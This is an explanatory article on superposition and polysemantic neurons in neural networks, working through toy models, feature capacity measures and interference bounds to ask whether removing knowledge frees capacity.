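# Superposition, polysemantic neurons, and whether removing knowledge frees capacity in neural networks

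## Neurons, features and three meanings of capacity

Polysemantic neurons are units in an artificial neural network that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have found them in image models and language models, and they make it hard to understand a network by looking at its neurons one at a time. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. If so, features compete for limited capacity. Whether a network that forgets one thing should therefore get better at others, and gain most by forgetting something that involves many neurons, depends largely on what "capacity" means.

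### Activations, directions and readouts

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

A layer of three neurons produces three numbers for each input. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A layer in a large language model has thousands of neurons, but the geometry works the same way.

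A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this text mentions a dog". Most of the research assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the layer records the feature by moving the point along that direction, further if the feature is stronger. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, write the activations as a sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. (Some authors use "feature" for the direction itself.)

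A later layer can recover a feature's value by taking a dot product, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of a readout direction and adds the results. If "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the value 5, the activations are (3, 4, 0), and the readout along the same direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the text also mentions a dog, and "dog" has the direction (0, 0, 1) and the value 2, the activations become (3, 4, 2). The French readout is still 5 because the two directions are perpendicular.

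If the dog feature had used the direction (1, 0, 0) instead, the activations would be (5, 4, 0) and the French readout would be 6.2. The extra 1.2 is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with the one being read. Here it equals the dog feature's value times the dot product of the two directions, 2 × 0.6.

The hypothesis that trained networks work this way has a fair amount of support, but its limits matter when the aim is to remove something from a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

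### Polysemantic neurons

In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue" whose activation would be large whenever the text contains that word and near zero otherwise. Turning the activation up or down would push the output towards or away from blue things. Such a neuron is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation in it, and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both.

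The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image model, and fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The evidence from language models covers many more neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A language model then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the team scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8 and acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

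These scores are a weak measure of how polysemantic language models are, though people cited them as one for years. A neuron can score badly because it responds to many things, or because it responds to one thing that people have no word for, as OpenAI pointed out at the time. Poor explanations could also lower a score, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than human labellers did. High scores were unreliable too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fires on all the strings that its explanation covers and on no others, and whether it has the causal role that the explanation implies. Even the most confident explanations of GPT-2 neurons were far from faithful.

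Inspecting neurons directly is slower but needs no score. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, examined 50 randomly chosen neurons from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that they typically activated in multiple unrelated contexts.

The 2023 count is out of date. Nick Cammarata, who started the GPT-2 labelling project, went back to the same model with newer AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its own classic examples and that superposition does not explain them at all. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped contour that a cat's face shares with the front of a car. In a preliminary audit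 of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he judged that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs.

How much this changes is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as before-and-after figures. The warning is fair because the first figure is the share of neurons whose machine-written explanation passed a numerical threshold, the second depends on a judgement about what counts as one job, and the two come from different models.

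Whether concepts count as "unrelated" can depend on whether we look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only the prompts, but it does the same thing both times. Judging by outputs, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This criterion is stricter than polysemanticity, because it doesn't count a neuron that contributes one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another.

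In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also move from asking whether a neuron is polysemantic to asking what role it plays in a computation. They describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second use for tornadoes. More data will not settle whether that neuron has one meaning or two.

### Mixed neurons without overlap

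Superposition has a firmer definition because it concerns the directions of features rather than human judgements about neurons. Following earlier work, Shi and colleagues set two conditions for a group of features to be in superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the group, and a single decoder must still be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The most interesting case is a layer that holds more such features than it has dimensions.

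Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, as an example from the same survey shows. A layer has two neurons and two features. French text changes only the first neuron's activation, so its direction is (1, 0). A mention of a dog changes only the second's, so its direction is (0, 1). Both neurons are monosemantic. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the French direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the dog direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71). French text now raises the activation of both neurons, while a mention of a dog lowers the first and raises the second. Each neuron therefore responds to two unrelated things.

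Yet the two directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A readout along (0.71, 0.71) therefore returns the French value, up to rounding, whether or not there is a dog in the text. The rotation loses no information, and anyone who knows the angle can reverse it. It changes only the position of the features relative to the neurons. If a third feature were added, at least one pair of features would have to overlap however the axes are turned, because a plane has no room for three mutually perpendicular directions.

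The rotation is harmless only if nothing treats the axes separately, but each neuron's non-linear function acts on its own axis. With a ReLU, a text that mentions a dog and is not French would produce (0, 0.71) instead of (−0.71, 0.71), and the French readout would be 0.5 rather than 0. This creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

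Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer some evidence that these axes matter in practice. They looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the layer's output, where another matrix has mixed the activations. They suspect that the non-linearity accounts for the difference. If they are right, rotation explains mixed output coordinates more naturally than mixed neurons, though it could still explain mixed neurons too.

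### Feature, storage and computational capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that the literature discusses as capacity. Two of them, along with a third quantity that concerns the weights, matter most for the effects of removing knowledge.

*Feature capacity* is the share of one dimension that a feature has to itself. For feature i, it equals ‖wᵢ‖⁴ divided by the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others scores 1. Two features of unit length with a dot product of 0.6 score 1 / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.74 each. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions in the layer, so the features share a limited budget. Feature capacity describes only geometry. It doesn't measure how much a feature contributes to the network's performance, or whether later layers use it.

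*Storage capacity* is the amount of information, in bits, that the network's weights can hold. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each cannot hold more than 16 billion bits, and a trained one may hold far fewer. Storage capacity is a different resource from the room in activation space, because activations change with every input while the weights stay the same.

*Computational capacity* is the number of functions of its features that a network of a given size can compute. Representing features takes less width than computing with them. Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit (2024), who showed that for certain families of yes-or-no functions, the width needed to represent the outputs grows only with the logarithm of their number, while a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of them, given limits on its depth and parameters. Ignoring constant factors, representing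 the outputs of a million functions takes a width of about twenty, while computing them takes a width of a few thousand.

Informal arguments about forgetting tend to confuse these meanings of capacity. Suppose a model loses the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It can still represent "this text is about Australia" and "the next word is Canberra" along the same directions as before, so it has gained no feature capacity. It has lost the link between them, which was stored in the weights, so if the loss frees anything, it frees storage. Conversely, an engineer can erase a feature's direction from one layer's activations without changing the weights in earlier layers that compute the feature. A spare dimension also doesn't mean the network has room to compute another function, as the gap between twenty and a few thousand shows.

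The benefits would also arrive at different times. A feature that is never active again cannot interfere with its neighbours, so readouts of the remaining features could improve immediately. Freed storage could help only after further training stores something new in it.

We can't work out how many dimensions a feature uses by counting the neurons it involves. In the rotated plane, each feature involves both neurons but still uses exactly one dimension, as it did before the rotation. This matters in practice because facts in language models do seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Such knowledge is "spread" in the sense that its representation involves many neurons, whether or not it takes up more capacity.

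The question about forgetting therefore has two parts. The first is whether spread-out knowledge uses more capacity than other knowledge and, if so, which kind of capacity. The second is whether unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, frees capacity in a way that makes the network better at anything else.

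## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Removing a feature can free room in a layer only if features were competing for that room. The clearest demonstration that they can compete is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely, using artificial data whose features they had defined, so they could check what happened to each feature.

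### The toy model

The model takes a list of d feature values, x₁ to x_d. Each feature is active with a small probability p, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. A matrix W turns the list into m activations, where m is smaller than d. The columns of W are the feature directions, w₁ to w_d, so the activations are the sum x₁w₁ + … + x_dw_d, as in the previous section.

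The model then has to recover all d values from the m activations. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU. The output is therefore ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between all pairs of feature directions. The diagonal entries determine how strongly each feature contributes to its own output, and the rest determine how much features interfere with each other.

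Training adjusts W and b to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all features, averaged over many inputs. Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed value of feature i and Iᵢ is that feature's importance. An error on a feature of importance 10 adds ten times as much to the sum as the same error on a feature of importance 1.

These ingredients reflect what Elhage and colleagues believe about real networks. Most words in a text are unrelated to any given topic, so most features should be sparse. Useful features probably outnumber neurons, since language models store facts about many obscure people. Some features reduce a network's errors far more than others. The ReLU stands in for the non-linear function that the next layer would apply when using the features.

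In one experiment, the model had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version without the ReLU stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more than five when the features were sparser. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and at high sparsity the most important ones did too.

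### Two features on one axis

We can see where the gain comes from in a layer with a single dimension. Shi and colleagues work through this case with two independent features whose values are always 0 or 1. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1, so the activation is h = x₁ − x₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, there are four possible cases:

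| Active features | Probability | Activation | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 0.09 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | 0.09 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both are read as zero. The average error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, or 2p² in general. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always reconstruct the other as zero. This is wrong whenever the dropped feature is active, so the average error is p, or 0.1. Sharing the axis therefore gives one fifth of the error here, and it gives less error than dropping a feature whenever p is below one half.

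The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, because a model that drops a feature could use the bias to output the feature's average value, 0.1, instead of zero. That reduces the error from 0.1 to p(1 − p) = 0.09 and moves the break-even point from p = 1/2 to p = 1/3. For sparse features the difference is small. Sharing is worthwhile because two rare events coincide much less often than either one occurs, so p² shrinks faster than p.

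### Why the readout has to be non-linear

Without the ReLU, the gain disappears. The best linear estimates of the two features are p + h/2 and p − h/2. At p = 0.1, when only the first feature is active, these give 0.6 and −0.4 instead of 1 and 0. Both features contribute equally to the activation's variance, so a linear readout can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01.

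With a linear readout, storing half of each of two features leaves the same total error as storing one fully and guessing the average of the other. At p = 0.1, each feature has a variance of 0.09. Storing half of each leaves an error of 0.045 per feature, or 0.09 in total. Storing only one leaves no error on that feature and 0.09 on the other.

The same holds in larger layers. For uncorrelated features that all have variance σ², Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can reduce the total squared error below σ²(d − m). A layer can reach this minimum without superposition if it stores m features perfectly and the readout gives the average value for each of the remaining d − m. By this measure, superposition has no advantage in a network with linear readouts.

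A linear probe, a simple readout trained to test whether a layer contains some feature, can therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer stores well. This makes a low score weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Elhage and colleagues explain the role of the ReLU by splitting the error into two parts. For a linear model with suitably simple inputs, the error is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

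The first sum falls as the model represents more features, because a fully represented feature has a direction of length 1. The second sum is the error from interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, whether their dot product is positive or negative. In a linear model, this error always cancels the benefit of representing any feature beyond the first m.

With the ReLU, if exactly one feature is active and has the value 1, the error becomes

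Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

Negative overlaps no longer cause errors for inactive features, because the ReLU turns a negative readout into zero, which is the correct value. A slightly negative bias extends this to small positive overlaps, but it also lowers the readouts of active features.

These formulas describe inputs with one active feature. When features are sparse, most inputs that have any active features have only one. With 20 features that are each independently active 1% of the time, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 16.5% have one, and fewer than 2% have two or more. Features that are active together still interfere and cause errors, but this happens rarely.

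### Triangles, pentagons and the least possible overlap

Three features fit into a plane if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with the value 1, the stored vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which reconstructs the input exactly without a bias.

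Five features in a plane are harder to separate. In a regular pentagon, each feature vector has a dot product of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference but leaves 0.31 in each neighbour's readout. A bias of −0.31 would remove that too, but it would also reduce the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69. The trained models compensate by making the vectors slightly longer. Even so, the bias can remove weakly active features along with the interference.

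Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. If d unit vectors share m dimensions, the sum of their squared dot products over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders, is at least d(d − m)/m. This minimum is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for the triangle and 5 × 3/2 = 7.5 for the pentagon, and both shapes reach it.

The proof uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how far the matrix stretches space along its principal axes. The diagonal of WᵀW consists of d ones, so the eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them can differ from zero, because the directions lie in only m dimensions. The squares of m numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m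 for the off-diagonal entries.

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the Welch bound on the worst pair. At least one pair must have a dot product whose size is √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For five it is about 0.61, while the pentagon's worst pair is at 0.81. The pentagon still suits the toy model because its large overlaps are negative. Both bounds depend only on the size of the overlaps, but with a ReLU the sign also matters a great deal.

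The sign probably also helps explain the most common arrangement in the experiments. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps, and m pairs of opposite directions reach that limit. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these opposite, or antipodal, pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. At other sparsity levels they found triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, often several in one model. Each shape occupied its own block of dimensions, perpendicular to the others, so features in different blocks did not interfere. The researchers thought the pattern "too elegant to be true" of networks in general and suspected it was partly a quirk of the model.

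The bounds are more informative for large layers. If 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is only 0.03, and it would hardly change with 100,000 features. Interference therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many the layer stores. If every overlap had size 0.03 and a random sign, 20 active features with the value 1 would typically disturb another feature's readout by about √20 × 0.03, or 0.13. With 1,000 active features, the disturbance would be about 0.95, nearly as large as a real signal. Deleting one rare feature would barely change the interference among the others.

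### How many features can be active at once

In the triangle, features interfere when they are active together. If two features have the value 1, each of them is read out as 1/2, so the model identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three have the value 1, their directions add up to zero and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

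*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue at the corners of the triangle. A dark red, made of red alone at one third strength, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with red at full strength and green and blue each at two thirds. If mixtures can contain at most two of the three colours, every point corresponds to a single mixture.

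They also prove how many features can be active at once if each feature is either 0 or 1 and the toy model's readout only has to identify the active ones. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and the dot product of every pair of feature directions has absolute value 1/7, the least that the Welch bound allows. With three active features, an inactive feature's dot product with the activations is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a suitable bias separates them. With four active features, an inactive feature can reach 4/7 and an active one can fall to 4/7, so no bias works for every input.

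Most inputs are easier to read than the worst case. In the same arrangement, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features that the readout identifies correctly, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. A well-arranged layer can identify the active features on nearly all random inputs when their number is up to the order of m/log d, but it is guaranteed to do so on every possible input only up to about the square root of m active features.

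Inputs that a model handles badly matter if someone is looking for them. Elhage and colleagues searched for the input changes that most damaged their toy models' output, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

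The toy model's readout is also weaker than the methods of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. A decoder can search for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations, instead of reading each feature separately. When two features of the triangle are active, the ReLU readout returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), while a search restricted to values of zero or more finds the correct answer, (1, 1, 0).

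The width a layer needs therefore depends on the decoder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares the two approaches for inputs with at most k active features out of d. With the search, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough. A single linear readout that must be accurate to within a fixed error on every such input needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², and a width of order k² log d is enough. For 20 active features out of a million, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give roughly 220 dimensions for the search and 5,500 for the linear readout. Adding a bias and a non-linear function after the linear readout doesn't help much in the worst case, which fits the square-root limit of Ivanitskiy and colleagues.

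Linear readouts can read a million features from a few thousand dimensions, which is consistent with the earlier result that they gain nothing from superposition, because the two results measure error differently. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of 0.001. A linear readout that is off by 0.1 on every input has a mean squared error of 0.01, ten times worse, yet it easily distinguishes 1 from 0. Whether a later layer can use the feature depends on whether it needs a low mean squared error or only needs to tell those two values apart.

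Garg and colleagues also show that features with overlapping directions need not interfere if the readout directions can differ from the feature directions. In the previous section, French had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and dog had (1, 0, 0), so reading French along its own direction picked up some of the dog feature. Reading along (0, 1.25, 0) instead would give the French value exactly. The toy model can't do this because it uses the same directions for storage and readout. When features outnumber dimensions, different readout directions can reduce the interference but not eliminate it. In the pentagon, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readout lowers the total squared error from 7.5 times that variance to 3 times.

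The claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features depends on the number of active features staying fixed as more are added. In the toy model, each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, so doubling the number of features also doubles the number active on a typical input. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the layer's width. The limit is 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the limit is about 22 features per dimension when p is 1% and about 145 when p is 0.1%.

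### When training drops, shares or separates features

So far all features have been equally important. To see how importance changes the outcome, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often both were active. At each setting they trained ten models and recorded what happened to the second feature. The resulting map is called a phase diagram, after the diagrams in physics that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

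We can reproduce its main regions with the earlier 0-or-1 features. If the second feature has importance I, keeping only the first gives a loss of Ip, keeping only the second gives a loss of p, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p².

| Probability active | Importance of second feature | Error if only first kept | Error if only second kept | Error if shared | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
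| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.044 | Keep first |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Share |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | Keep second |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00275 | Share |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Share |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | Share |

A fairly common feature has the dimension to itself if it is much more important than the other feature, and is not represented if it is much less important. Features of similar importance share the dimension. As features become rarer, they share it over a wider range of relative importance. The toy model's values vary between 0 and 1, which moves the boundaries between these outcomes but doesn't change the general pattern.

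The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement switches as soon as one error falls below another. A tiny change in p or I can take the second feature from having no direction to having a full-length one. With three features in two dimensions, an important feature can also have its own dimension because the other two share the remaining one. Whether a feature shares a dimension therefore depends on the other features as well as on its own properties.

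The diagram is more complicated than described above. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without a bias. He found another arrangement in which the directions of two important and often active features point the same way. The layer then stores roughly the sum of the two features, so their separate values cannot be recovered. He also found that some changes between arrangements are gradual. Researchers at Redwood Research reproduced the diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other non-linear functions in place of the ReLU.

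Elhage and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on what happens when a feature matters less. They began with five equal features arranged as a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them was active. The other features' directions moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions for the other four features and no direction for the rare one.

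The remaining four features therefore took over the space the fifth had used. But each arrangement came from a separate training run, so the experiment doesn't show that an already trained network would rearrange itself after losing a feature. It might not, because the same team found that training had trouble moving between arrangements and often ended in one that was not the best. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for this in models with two dimensions. Regular polygons with five to eight corners are points where the error has no slope, even when they leave some features out, so training that follows the slope can settle there.

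Correlations between features also affect which ones share dimensions. In one experiment, a model had ten dimensions for two groups of ten features, and the features in each group were always active together. The trained model made the directions within each group almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the groups. When there wasn't enough room for this, features that occurred together had neighboring directions, or merged into one direction that represented their combined strength but not the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions.

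If real networks follow the same pattern, a feature overlaps most with features from unrelated contexts. That would fit the odd combinations of features researchers report in polysemantic neurons. It would also limit the immediate benefit of removing a feature, because those overlapping features are rarely active at the same time as the one removed.

### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

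The toy model's middle layer has no privileged basis because it applies no non-linear function to its activations. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the middle layer as well, using ten features and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest error.

When features were active at least half the time, each of the five neurons responded to one feature, and the layer dropped the other five features. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons still responded to one feature each, and the other two encoded three more features between them. When features were active less than about 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic. One layer can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the most important features tend to have neurons to themselves.

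This version is somewhat artificial, because the extra ReLU does nothing useful. When the middle layer had a bias, training shifted the neurons into a range where the ReLU had no effect. Evidence that neurons can perform useful computation while sharing features comes from other experiments, in which the network has to compute something.

Counting neurons would mislead us about the sparsest models, as it would with the rotated plane in the previous section. When features were active at most 4% of the time, each of the ten features corresponded to a different pair of the five neurons, which form ten pairs in total. In the densest models, the layer held only five features, each with its own neuron. Each feature in the sparsest models therefore involved twice as many neurons, but had on average half as much room because twice as many features shared the layer.

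## How limited width is divided among features

When ten features share five dimensions, as in the sparsest of those models, each has half a dimension on average. The division can be very unequal, though, so removing a feature may free a lot of room or none. To predict how much, we need a way to measure the room each feature takes up and an explanation of how training divides room among features.

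### Measuring a feature's share

As the first section explained, a feature's capacity is the share of one dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Each overlap with another direction increases the denominator and so reduces the share. A feature with no direction has a share of 0 by convention.

In the toy models, each feature's share of a dimension is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. The shares in each shape add up to the number of dimensions it occupies.

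A feature's share also depends on the length of its direction. If two features lie on the same axis and their directions have squared lengths n₁ and n₂, the first has a share of n₁/(n₁ + n₂). If n₁ and n₂ start out equal, doubling n₁ raises the first feature's share from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the second's to 1/3. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain how a network can lose a feature while learning something else. The feature's own direction may shrink, or an overlapping direction may grow.

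### Why the shares have a fixed limit

The shares of all features cannot add up to more than m, the number of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) proved this limit and gave an intuitive interpretation of Cᵢ.

Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we read feature i along its own direction wᵢ, the readout has covariance ‖wᵢ‖² with the feature and variance Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)². The squared correlation between the two is therefore Cᵢ, which means Cᵢ is the fraction of the feature's variance that a readout along wᵢ can explain.

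A feature's best linear readout may use another direction, so it explains at least as much as the feature's share. As the previous section explained, linear readouts of d features with variance 1 have a total squared error of at least d − m. Guessing the average of every feature would give an error of d, so the best linear readouts can explain at most m in total. The shares therefore add up to at most m.

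*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short algebraic version of this proof. It compares Cᵢ with the leverage score, wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺wᵢ, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, this score is the fraction of variance that the best linear readout explains. The scores of all features sum to exactly the number of dimensions that the directions span.

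The shares can add up to less than the full width. In the first section's example, two features with a dot product of 0.6 had shares of about 0.74 each, so the shares total 1.47 in a plane that holds only these two. Scherlis and colleagues suggest an alternative measure of capacity, equal to the leverage score. Both features would score 1 on this measure, which reflects that suitable readouts can recover both exactly. The two measures agree whenever the shares add up to the full width.

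Toy models use nearly all of their width. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and varied how often features were active from 1% to 100% of the time. In all these settings, the features' shares added up to approximately the number of dimensions, with slightly more unused width when features were very sparse. They checked this only in toy models.

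Scherlis and colleagues worked out which arrangements of features use the full width. The features must fall into one or more blocks that are perpendicular to each other, and the directions within each block must be balanced, so that no axis of the block is stronger than another. Within a block, each feature's share is proportional to the squared length of its direction. The triangles and pentagons are small blocks of this kind, but a block can also contain hundreds of features with very different shares.

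### A model with an exact solution

To find out which division of the width is best, Scherlis and colleagues used a simpler network than the ReLU model. It receives d independent features, x₁ to x_d, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its task is to compute a single number,

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_dx_d².

The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It multiplies the feature's square in the target, whereas importance in the ReLU model multiplied the error on a feature. Each of the network's m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias. With as many neurons as features, the network could give each feature its own neuron and compute y exactly, but with fewer it has to drop some features or let them share neurons.

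When features share, the output contains two kinds of error. The network may give xᵢ² the coefficient ‖wᵢ‖² instead of vᵢ. It may also add products such as xᵢxⱼ, which do not occur in the target at all, whenever the directions of two features overlap. With the best bias, the average squared error is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is the average of xᵢ⁴ when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variance comes from rare large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Sparse features have a higher kurtosis, because a feature that is usually zero must take large values on the remaining inputs to have a variance of 1. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, k is 9/(5p), which is 5 for a feature active 36% of the time and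 180 for one active 1% of the time.

The formula shows why sparse features tend to share dimensions. As k grows, the penalty for a wrong coefficient on a feature increases, while the penalty for an overlap stays the same. A network with sparse features therefore does better when it represents many of them, even with some interference.

In the interference term, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the other features add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ², where nᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ. The total error therefore splits into one part per feature, and each part depends only on that feature's length and share. The features affect each other only because the same m dimensions must be divided among them.

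### Equal marginal returns

Choosing the best length for a given share leaves feature i with an error of

(k − 1)vᵢ² − (k − 1)²vᵢ²Cᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2).

The marginal return, which is the rate at which this error falls as the share grows, is

2(k − 1)²vᵢ² / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)².

If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so each further increase in capacity reduces the error by less than the one before. If k is below 3, the returns increase, so the best allocation gives a whole dimension to each of the m most important features and nothing to the rest. If k is exactly 3, the returns are constant, and any division of the width among equally important features gives the same error.

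When returns diminish, the best division gives all features with a share between 0 and 1 the same marginal return. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower return to one with a higher return would reduce the total error. A feature whose return stays above this shared level even when it has a whole dimension keeps the whole dimension, while a feature whose return is below it even for the first bit of capacity gets no capacity.

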